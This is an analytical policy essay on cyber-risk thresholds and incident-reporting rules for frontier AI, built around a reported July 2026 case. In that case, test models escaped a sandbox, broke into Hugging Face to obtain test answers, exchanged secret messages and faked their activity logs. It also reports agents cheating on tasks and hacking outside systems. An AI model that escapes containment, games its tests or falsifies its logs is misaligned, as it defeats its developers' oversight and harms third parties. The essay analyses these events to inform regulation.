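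The victim's position in the economy may predict damage better than the attacker's skill does, because an attacker of ordinary ability can do great damage by breaking into a supplier that many others depend on. Change Healthcare handled payments for a large part of American medicine, so one break-in left thousands of doctors without income. In Cyentia's 2021 study, insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of the 50 incidents, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the losses.

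This record fits some company thresholds better than others. Microsoft's threshold, which covers models that help low- and medium-skilled attackers with highly disruptive attacks, fits the Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare attacks fairly well. Amazon's threshold requires a model to help find new, high-value flaws, and neither attack needed one. OpenAI's Critical threshold would also miss a model that could only repeat those two attacks, though its High threshold might cover the model if it automated the whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A company that watches only for new exploits could overlook a model that is very good at trying stolen passwords at thousands of suppliers.

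These studies classify attackers by who they are rather than by their skill, although a state operation can be clumsy and a criminal group can include excellent programmers. The University of Maryland's database of cyber events records each attacker's type and motive and the effects of the attack. Researchers could combine it with loss data, but they would still have to grade the skill behind each attack. Guru and colleagues graded skill directly and found only a weak relationship with their risk score, which does not measure money lost. Until someone measures both skill and money lost for the same attacks, the data can show that states have been behind a disproportionate share of recent large losses, but not that greater skill was the reason.

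## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A California official later testified that it fell outside SB 53's reporting rule.

### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox with no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI, the models were looking for the answers to the test.

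KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found a message board they could use to coordinate, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

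Much of this detail comes from an investigation that OpenAI voluntarily allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to conduct. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. The fullest independent account therefore omits much that a regulator would want to know.

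### Four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident, but their laws were not yet in force in July.

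| Category | What the law requires | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised model weights | Unauthorized access, changes or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | A model out of control that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
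| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

The breach meets SB 53's human-oversight condition, which most cyberattacks fail. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The breach fell short of what the legislature described only in the amount of harm it caused.

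The first three categories leave a large gap in their coverage of financial damage. None of them would apply if escaped agents erased $900 million of data and hurt nobody, yet the loss-of-control category would apply if the agents caused an accident in which one person broke a wrist. Legislators may have had good reasons to put people before property, but it is hard to see why a state would want to be told about that injury and not about a $900 million loss.

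### Whether the deception category applied

In the LawAI commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that only the deception category could have required a report, and that even that category arguably did not.

The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. They may have been deceiving OpenAI, or just using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

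Later evidence makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs are much stronger evidence of deception than an escape is, although it would still matter whether the agents faked them to mislead OpenAI's monitors or for some other reason.

The next condition concerns the setting, and SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack in a confined setting. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding that kind of evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the words better. The exclusion would clearly have applied if OpenAI had been testing whether its models would lie to their monitors, and they had lied.

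Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most capability improvements. A breach with limited costs is also far less severe than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

The opposite view is reasonable because the law's test is what an incident *demonstrates*, which suggests that an event can qualify by revealing a danger as well as by creating one. Before July, a developer might have put the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack by its unsupervised agents at 0.1%. After watching hundreds of them attack a real company, it might raise its estimate to 0.5%. A fivefold rise in estimated risk sounds like a material increase, but another developer could answer that 0.5% is still small.

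Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident reveals greater danger, until they have more information. A report is supposed to supply that information, but under SB 53 the developer has to answer both questions before it knows whether to report. If it answers them in its own favor, it doesn't report, and the state has no report to check.

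### What California said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is a fair description of the law, and a sensible aim. If criminals steal an AI company's payroll records, the office that handles catastrophic AI risk doesn't need to know. But in this case the attackers were the AI company's own models, which raises the separate question of whether such attacks should be reportable. The statement also does not explain why the deception category failed to cover this one. Snow testified to the state's conclusion about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, which are the best evidence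 of deception.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A reporting rule this narrow makes compliance hard to judge, because a lack of reports could mean either that no reportable incidents have happened or that developers are not reporting them.

### What SB 1047 would have required

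The vetoed SB 1047 had a much broader reporting rule. The California Legislature defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- a model autonomously does something other than what a user requested;
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights escape or become public by accident;
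- technical or administrative controls critically fail;
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm.

Developers would have had to tell the attorney general about the incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe that it had happened.

The Hugging Face breach fits this list well. The failure of the sandbox would probably have counted as a critical failure of technical controls, even if OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the agents were still doing what their users had asked, since the researchers had told them to solve hacking problems. SB 1047 let developers run "reasonable" evaluations without first completing the assessment it required for other uses, but its reporting duty had no exception for evaluations.

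In late July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right about SB 1047, but a developer could have denied that the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, much as it could deny a material increase in catastrophic risk under SB 53. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 did not also require deception or injury. It used a damage threshold to define critical harm, and developers would have had to report events that made such harm more likely.

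### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act takes a third approach. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

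Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), a Lawfare article, concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the EU's AI Office, but the breach did not lead to a report under SB 53 in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

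The European definition is still based mostly on harm, but it has no casualty or dollar figures. A company doesn't need to estimate whether the damage exceeds $1 billion, although it must decide whether harm to property is "serious". The clause on fundamental rights can apply even when nobody has lost money. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, so the breach could qualify if it exposed personal data. In late July it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

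A near miss could still go unreported in Europe. If agents escaped from a sandbox and their developer caught them before they reached anyone else's systems, the escape might not lead to any of the listed outcomes, so the AI Office might not learn that the containment had failed.

### OpenAI's request to change SB 53

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

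OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This resembles a task threshold because it describes what the model does and doesn't require a minimum loss or an attacker whom the model helps. The word "could" suggests that some failed attempts would also count.

The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it has gaps. An agent that wiped a hospital's records without exposing them might not have compromised anything "confidential". The proposal also would not cover an attack on the developer's own network, because no third party would be involved, although California alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,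 2026) describes the main request as a duty to monitor. The developer would learn of an incident through monitoring, but the state would learn of it only if the law also required a report.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to ask for these rules. It said that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and had delayed research at great cost. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that a large company could absorb such costs more easily than its competitors. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details, such as which developers it would cover, but it doesn't make monitoring a bad idea.

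The California legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 between OpenAI's request and early December. OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislative session ended. In late October, state lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to Leathley (2026) in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. The FRONTIER Act, which has a wider reporting rule, was still pending in the U.S. House.

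Newsom's office defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing that definition will take another bill. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency limited power to adjust the reporting rules, so that the state doesn't need new legislation each time models fail in an unexpected way.

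### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* by the California Attorney General's Office cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers the community at large.

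Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

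Neither law has a damage threshold. The state has to prove that OpenAI's practices were deceptive, unfair or unlawful, or that they endanger the public, but not that the breach was a catastrophe. A breach too small to report can therefore still lead to a major lawsuit. OpenAI can answer that laws on business practices are a poor substitute for rules on testing AI models, because they gave the company little specific guidance in advance on how to contain its models.

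The possible fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has reportedly admitted to as one violation, each defendant would owe more than $200,000. The total could be much higher if it counted every misled customer. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The orders that Bonta wants may matter more than the fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

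The dispute over information is a good argument for a clearer reporting rule. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted to the 80 losses of control but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but four months after the breach, the state was still going to court over facts that a reporting law could have required OpenAI to disclose within days. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would not have had to disclose all of them, because the law's reports need little more than a date and a brief summary, as Arnold and Llerena note.

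### Near misses

The most obvious criticism of a damage threshold for reporting is that it ignores near misses. Suppose that escaped agents break into outside systems 200 times a year, and that one in 2,000 of these intrusions does $1 billion of damage. A state that received reports only of the billion-dollar cases would wait ten years, on average, for its first one. If it received reports of every intrusion, it would have about 2,000 cases to learn from in that time.

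Soon after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies, alleges that agents tried to hack a University of New Mexico library, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these incidents seems to have caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

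The Hugging Face breach showed that OpenAI's agents could break into a company that supplies AI models and data to many others, and that OpenAI might not notice. Officials would want to know this whatever the agents' goal was. These agents wanted the answers to a test, and it would have taken more than bad luck for that to cost $1 billion, so the breach was arguably not a near miss in the way that two airliners almost colliding is. But most of the largest cyber losses have involved insiders or third parties such as suppliers, and if agents with a different goal had tampered with files that thousands of companies download from Hugging Face, the damage could have been enormous.

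Defenders of a damage threshold rightly reply that it keeps reports few and serious. The nonprofits' complaint cites reports that AI companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds and then thousands of events in which models had acted without human intervention. In one of its examples, an agent got around a paywall to see vote counts in Georgia. If every such event were reportable, officials could easily overlook a serious one, as has happened with some reporting systems in other fields.

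Reading the reports would be manageable. If 5,000 arrived in a year and each took two hours, about six full-time analysts could review them. Sorting them would be harder, because short reports may not show whether a paywall incident and a break-in at a health database have the same cause. A state agency that found a pattern might also lack the power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports have little value unless they reach officials who can assess and use them, which for national security will often mean the federal government.

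The reply justifies a narrow rule, but not one as narrow as SB 53's. A government would usually learn of an attack that killed 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property without a report from the developer, so the rule adds the least information about the incidents it most clearly covers. Arnold and Llerena suggest the threshold should depend on how demanding the report is. Developers could send brief notices about a wide range of events and full reports only about the worst. They could also combine less urgent events into periodic reports, which would reduce the number of documents and avoid penalizing the companies that look hardest for problems.

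A middle course would be to require developers to report promptly whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems. The rule would cover the Hugging Face breach but not a model cheating on a test inside its sandbox. It would need an exception for security testing that the target had agreed to, and it would miss escapes that the developer stopped in time. But a developer could apply it within a day or two, without estimating the damage or deciding whether the model had been deceptive.

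### When there is no attacker to help

The breach also exposes a weakness of attacker-skill thresholds, which are based on the assumption that the model is helping a human attacker. The researchers who had set the agents a test gained no ability to attack Hugging Face that they wanted or used, so the uplift, taken literally, was zero.

Testers applying an attacker-skill threshold would probably still have found these models dangerous, because a model that can break into a company by itself could also do so for a novice who asked. The threshold's main weaknesses are when it applies and which safeguards it leads to. If a company considers only whom its model will help after release, it may not take precautions while the model is still in testing. Identity checks, account bans and refusals can stop a criminal customer, but they don't help when the developer is running the model with the filters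 switched off.

A task threshold doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, applies whether a criminal, a researcher or no one chose the target.

But OpenAI had used task thresholds since April 2025, and they did not prevent the breach. A developer has to let a model try to hack something to find out whether it has crossed such a threshold, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test of this kind. The developer therefore needs strong containment before it knows the result. It could decide how strong based on an earlier version of the model, or by assuming that each new model is somewhat more capable than the last. OpenAI moved in this direction with its August security rules for Astra.

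Task thresholds also measure what a model *can* do, not what it will do without being asked. Two models could get the same score on a hacking test even if one stayed in its sandbox and the other left to look for the answers. METR had already found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so some tendency to break rules was visible before July. A developer could test for this tendency by giving a model a task it can finish only by unauthorized means, then counting how often it uses them. If a model did so once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs would miss the behavior about 90% of the time, but the model would break the rules about 100 times over 100,000 runs.

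## How laws and proposals combine the two kinds of threshold

California's SB 53 already uses both kinds of threshold. The legislature set the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and each large developer must publish, in its frontier AI framework, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could cause that much harm. The developer chooses these capability thresholds and can test its models against them, but nobody can directly test a model against the damage threshold.

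This arrangement works only if a model below the company's capability threshold is very unlikely to cause harm above the state's damage threshold. SB 53 does not assign anyone to check whether this is true.

### What SB 53 lets a developer choose

A framework has to describe how the developer sets its thresholds, tests models against them, and uses outside assessors. The thresholds don't have to be measurable, specify an attacker, or rest on an estimate of harm. The law doesn't require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public, but not for choosing a poor threshold.

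Suppose a framework treats a model as a catastrophic cyber risk only if it can shut down a power company's network without help in nine of ten attempts. A model that succeeds in three of ten falls below the threshold, so the framework requires no extra safeguards. But a criminal who tried ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would still comply with SB 53 if it published the threshold, followed it and described the risk in good faith.

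A developer can also change its threshold. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval and can make the change after seeing a model's scores. Allowing revisions makes sense because benchmarks go out of date within months, but it also lets a company raise a threshold that its next product would otherwise cross. Only public criticism would discourage this.

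Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. This seems to overstate the law, because SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no limit on the risk itself. Brookings' praise for the annual framework updates and quarterly summaries to regulators is more justified. These could help officials notice if a company keeps raising a threshold, although officials could not order the company to lower it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly criticizes SB 53 for giving officials no legal authority to act when they learn of an imminent catastrophe.

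### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

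OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

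The evidence about autonomy was also in dispute. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI added cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached High, but it did not add the misbehavior safeguards, although it could not definitively rule out autonomy either.

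The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public penalty or ruling on the complaint appears to have followed. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face breach and under older laws, so the case is unlikely to settle what the framework required in February.

OpenAI and the Midas Project both accepted that the model should be treated as High, but they disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do once a model crossed that threshold. Under SB 53, the state enforces the commitments a company writes for itself, so vague wording can protect the company and precise promises are riskier to make. The Midas Project would have had much less to complain about if a developer's framework had promised only to refuse harmful requests.

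### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

In 2024, before SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two kinds of threshold. They argued that risk thresholds are more principled but capability thresholds are easier to evaluate, so companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

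Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit the likelihood and severity of harm, which are what the public cares about. A capability is only a proxy for harm. A model with dangerous abilities may cause little damage if attackers can't access it or if defenders are well prepared. Companies that consider whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely that is, may restrict models unnecessarily.

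A risk threshold also lets a company compare different dangers. If it sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, it may unknowingly accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other. A common risk limit would help it see where more spending on safety would prevent the most harm, although Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates alone could show this. Setting the limit in advance adds pressure to act on the estimates. A risk limit also leaves companies free to find better safeguards, whereas requiring particular safeguards might lock in methods that soon become outdated.

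The main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risks are very hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers' plans and society's weak points. Companies can also use the uncertainty to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. People also disagree about how much to value a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

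Capability tests have much smaller errors than risk estimates, so Koessler and colleagues give them the larger role in decisions. A company would use risk models to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed its limit without added safeguards, and set its capability threshold there.

They want risk estimates to inform the capability threshold but not determine it, at least until the estimates improve. A company might keep its capability threshold despite an alarming risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust it. The risk threshold could also play a direct but limited part in a release decision. If a new model's estimated risk exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator.

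Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the risk threshold. In SB 53, the legislature set only part of that threshold. It fixed the severity of the harm and left developers to decide what likelihood is acceptable. Legislators could not simply copy a likelihood from another industry, because the accepted figures vary widely. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries.

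The limit also has to specify which attacks it covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the dangers from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. If a cyber limit applied separately to phishing, ransomware and attacks on power grids, a developer could divide its threats into ever narrower categories until each one fell below the limit.

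### Whether the derivation works

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the risk model. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model adds a billion-dollar attack. Criminals make 50 attempts a year, each success costs at least $1 million, and losses follow the power law used earlier. For such a small risk, the largest uplift the limit allows is roughly:

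permitted uplift = 0.001 ÷ (attempts × share of successes that cost over $1 billion)

| Exponent of the power law | Share of successes above $1 billion | Permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 percentage points |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 63 percentage points |

The model in the power company example gives middling criminals ten points of uplift. It would be far above the capability threshold if the exponent were 0.7 or 1, and far below it if the exponent were 1.5. The derivation therefore moves the uncertainty from the release decision to the choice of threshold without reducing it.

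A derived threshold can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If criminals began making 500 attempts a year instead of 50, the permitted uplift with an exponent of 1 would fall from 2 points to 0.2. A developer would have to repeat the calculation whenever the number of attackers changed or, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, use a direct estimate of risk as a second check.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the method is difficult to apply. Jackson and colleagues found no standard way to turn test results into probabilities, and the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave companies suggest that few had even set a clear limit on risk by 2025.

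Still, a company that promises to act on "material" uplift also makes assumptions about attackers and losses, but doesn't write them down. If it published a calculation like the one above, critics could dispute the number of attempts or the exponent. They could also identify thresholds that are too high under every plausible assumption, which would be useful even if nobody could agree on the right one.

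### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to this method than SB 53 does. It lists "cyber offence" among four risks that signatories developing the most capable models must always assess. The definition gives no casualty or dollar figures. It covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, whether by making attacks easier for more people or by increasing the damage that attackers can do. The definition also includes automated flaw discovery and exploit writing.

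Signatories to the code define their own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and signatories may add risk estimates. They must also leave a margin of safety and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A signatory would therefore have trouble defending a threshold of "meaningful" uplift with no test attached. Each company still decides where its tiers begin, but it must give its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question it.

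The code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident in its own right, with an initial report due within five days. This goes beyond the outcomes listed in the AI Act, such as death or serious harm to property. Herbosch and Bastians find the European Commission's decision to include such breaches compelling, because reporting is meant to tell officials about risks that AI companies already know about.

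The code and the Commission's guidelines on the act are both voluntary. Neither binds a court, although Herbosch and Bastians call them the most authoritative reading available without a ruling. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". This gives companies a reason to sign, but a company that refuses can argue that the act itself requires less.

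### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, developers would still choose their own thresholds, but outsiders would check whether those thresholds are good enough. The bill calls them "risk thresholds", although they are meant to identify dangerous capabilities.

Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. An auditor would have had to judge whether OpenAI's framework required the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. But a compliance audit can't correct a bad threshold. A company that promised to act only when its model succeeded in nine of ten attacks would pass if it kept that promise.

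The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would judge whether the framework and safeguards are *adequate*, so it could object to the nine-in-ten threshold itself. It would have to report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information showed that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid.

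License applicants would have to submit their benchmarks and methods and explain how they would keep them current. The department would have to revoke a license if advances in technology made the methods obsolete. This is a sensible way to deal with saturated benchmarks, because verifiers could replace a test without waiting for Congress to amend the law.

Some of the incentives are weaker. Developers would choose and retain their verifiers, which could reward lenient ones, although the bill requires rules on conflicts of interest. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes they fail to prevent, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their willful misconduct. A careless verifier would therefore mostly risk losing its license, perhaps only after a disaster exposed the mistake.

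Verifiers would also have to apply a difficult standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. If two models each carried a 1% annual chance of an attack costing $500 billion, each would have an expected loss of $5 billion a year. A model worth $40 billion a year to its users would pass and one worth $3 billion would fail, even if they had identical scores on every hacking test.

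Benefits matter, since a model that helps attackers find flaws can also help defenders fix them. But verifying benefits takes different expertise from testing a model's hacking ability. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated benefits from company revenue, and warn that this method would miss much of AI's value, such as scientific advances. The people who benefit may also differ from those who lose electricity or medical care in an attack. A safer rule would set a fixed maximum risk and weigh benefits only below it, as British nuclear regulators do.

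### Reports without harm, and orders that need it

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule uses almost no damage threshold. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, or any unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. They would have 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified as a loss of control whether or not the models had deceived OpenAI.

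However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The term clearly covers agents that break into another company, but it might also cover an agent that deletes the wrong file and ignores an instruction to stop. The penalties would encourage developers to report doubtful cases. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. The department would need to define the term by regulation to avoid thousands of trivial reports.

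The bill also uses the damage threshold to set when the government could stop a model. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk of harm above the statutory figures. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

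This power fills the gap that ARI identified, and because it covers internal use, it could apply to a dangerous test like OpenAI's. But the secretary would have to predict a billion-dollar loss in an emergency, when there is little time to build a risk model. An additional trigger based on capability would be easier to apply. For example, the secretary could pause a model that had broken into outside systems until its developer showed that the containment worked.

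### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations for governments. It keeps SB 53's approach to defining catastrophic risk and names offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that developers must assess. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure, if they also had large AI revenues or research budgets.

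The most useful part is a risk report, due at least every six months, in which developers would have to explain how their models' capabilities relate to each threat they track and how much risk remains after safeguards. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information. In the power company example, a developer that published the success rate in its simulated network would also have to explain why that rate did or did not imply a serious risk of long blackouts.

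An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the risk. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient. Under one of its enforcement options, an agency could act against a model if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, but not based on the agency's own estimate. This would guard against political abuse but leave the public dependent on the evaluator's judgment.

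Anthropic's rule for reporting incidents is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic's rule would cover stolen weights even if no one was hurt, but it would cover a loss of control only if that caused death or injury. The Hugging Face breach, a month later, would have raised the same question about deception that it raised under SB 53.

In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's damage thresholds. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to seek an order from a federal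 court.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act's.

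Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that the government can never use that power. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that the damage threshold came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

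California's use of these figures is a weak justification for copying them into Anthropic's draft, because they serve a different purpose in California's law. In SB 53, they mainly determine which risks developers write about, so a high figure makes disclosures less complete. In Anthropic's draft, they limit when the government can intervene, so a high figure could leave a dangerous model in use. The department would also have to prove its forecast in court, even though such forecasts are uncertain.

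### Who can change the thresholds

| Design | Job of the harm definition | Who sets capability thresholds | Who checks them | How the rules can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Defines the risks to assess and some reportable incidents | Each large developer | Attorney general, for compliance only | Developers revise their own thresholds; new harm figures need a new law |
| EU Code of Practice | Describes large-scale attacks without figures | Each signatory, in measurable tiers | EU AI Office | Signatories revise their tiers; the Commission can approve a new code |
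| FRONTIER Act bill | Defines the risks to assess and the grounds for emergency orders | Each large developer, under federal minimum rules | Auditors for compliance; licensed verifiers for adequacy at the largest developers | Regulations can change the minimum rules; new harm figures need Congress |
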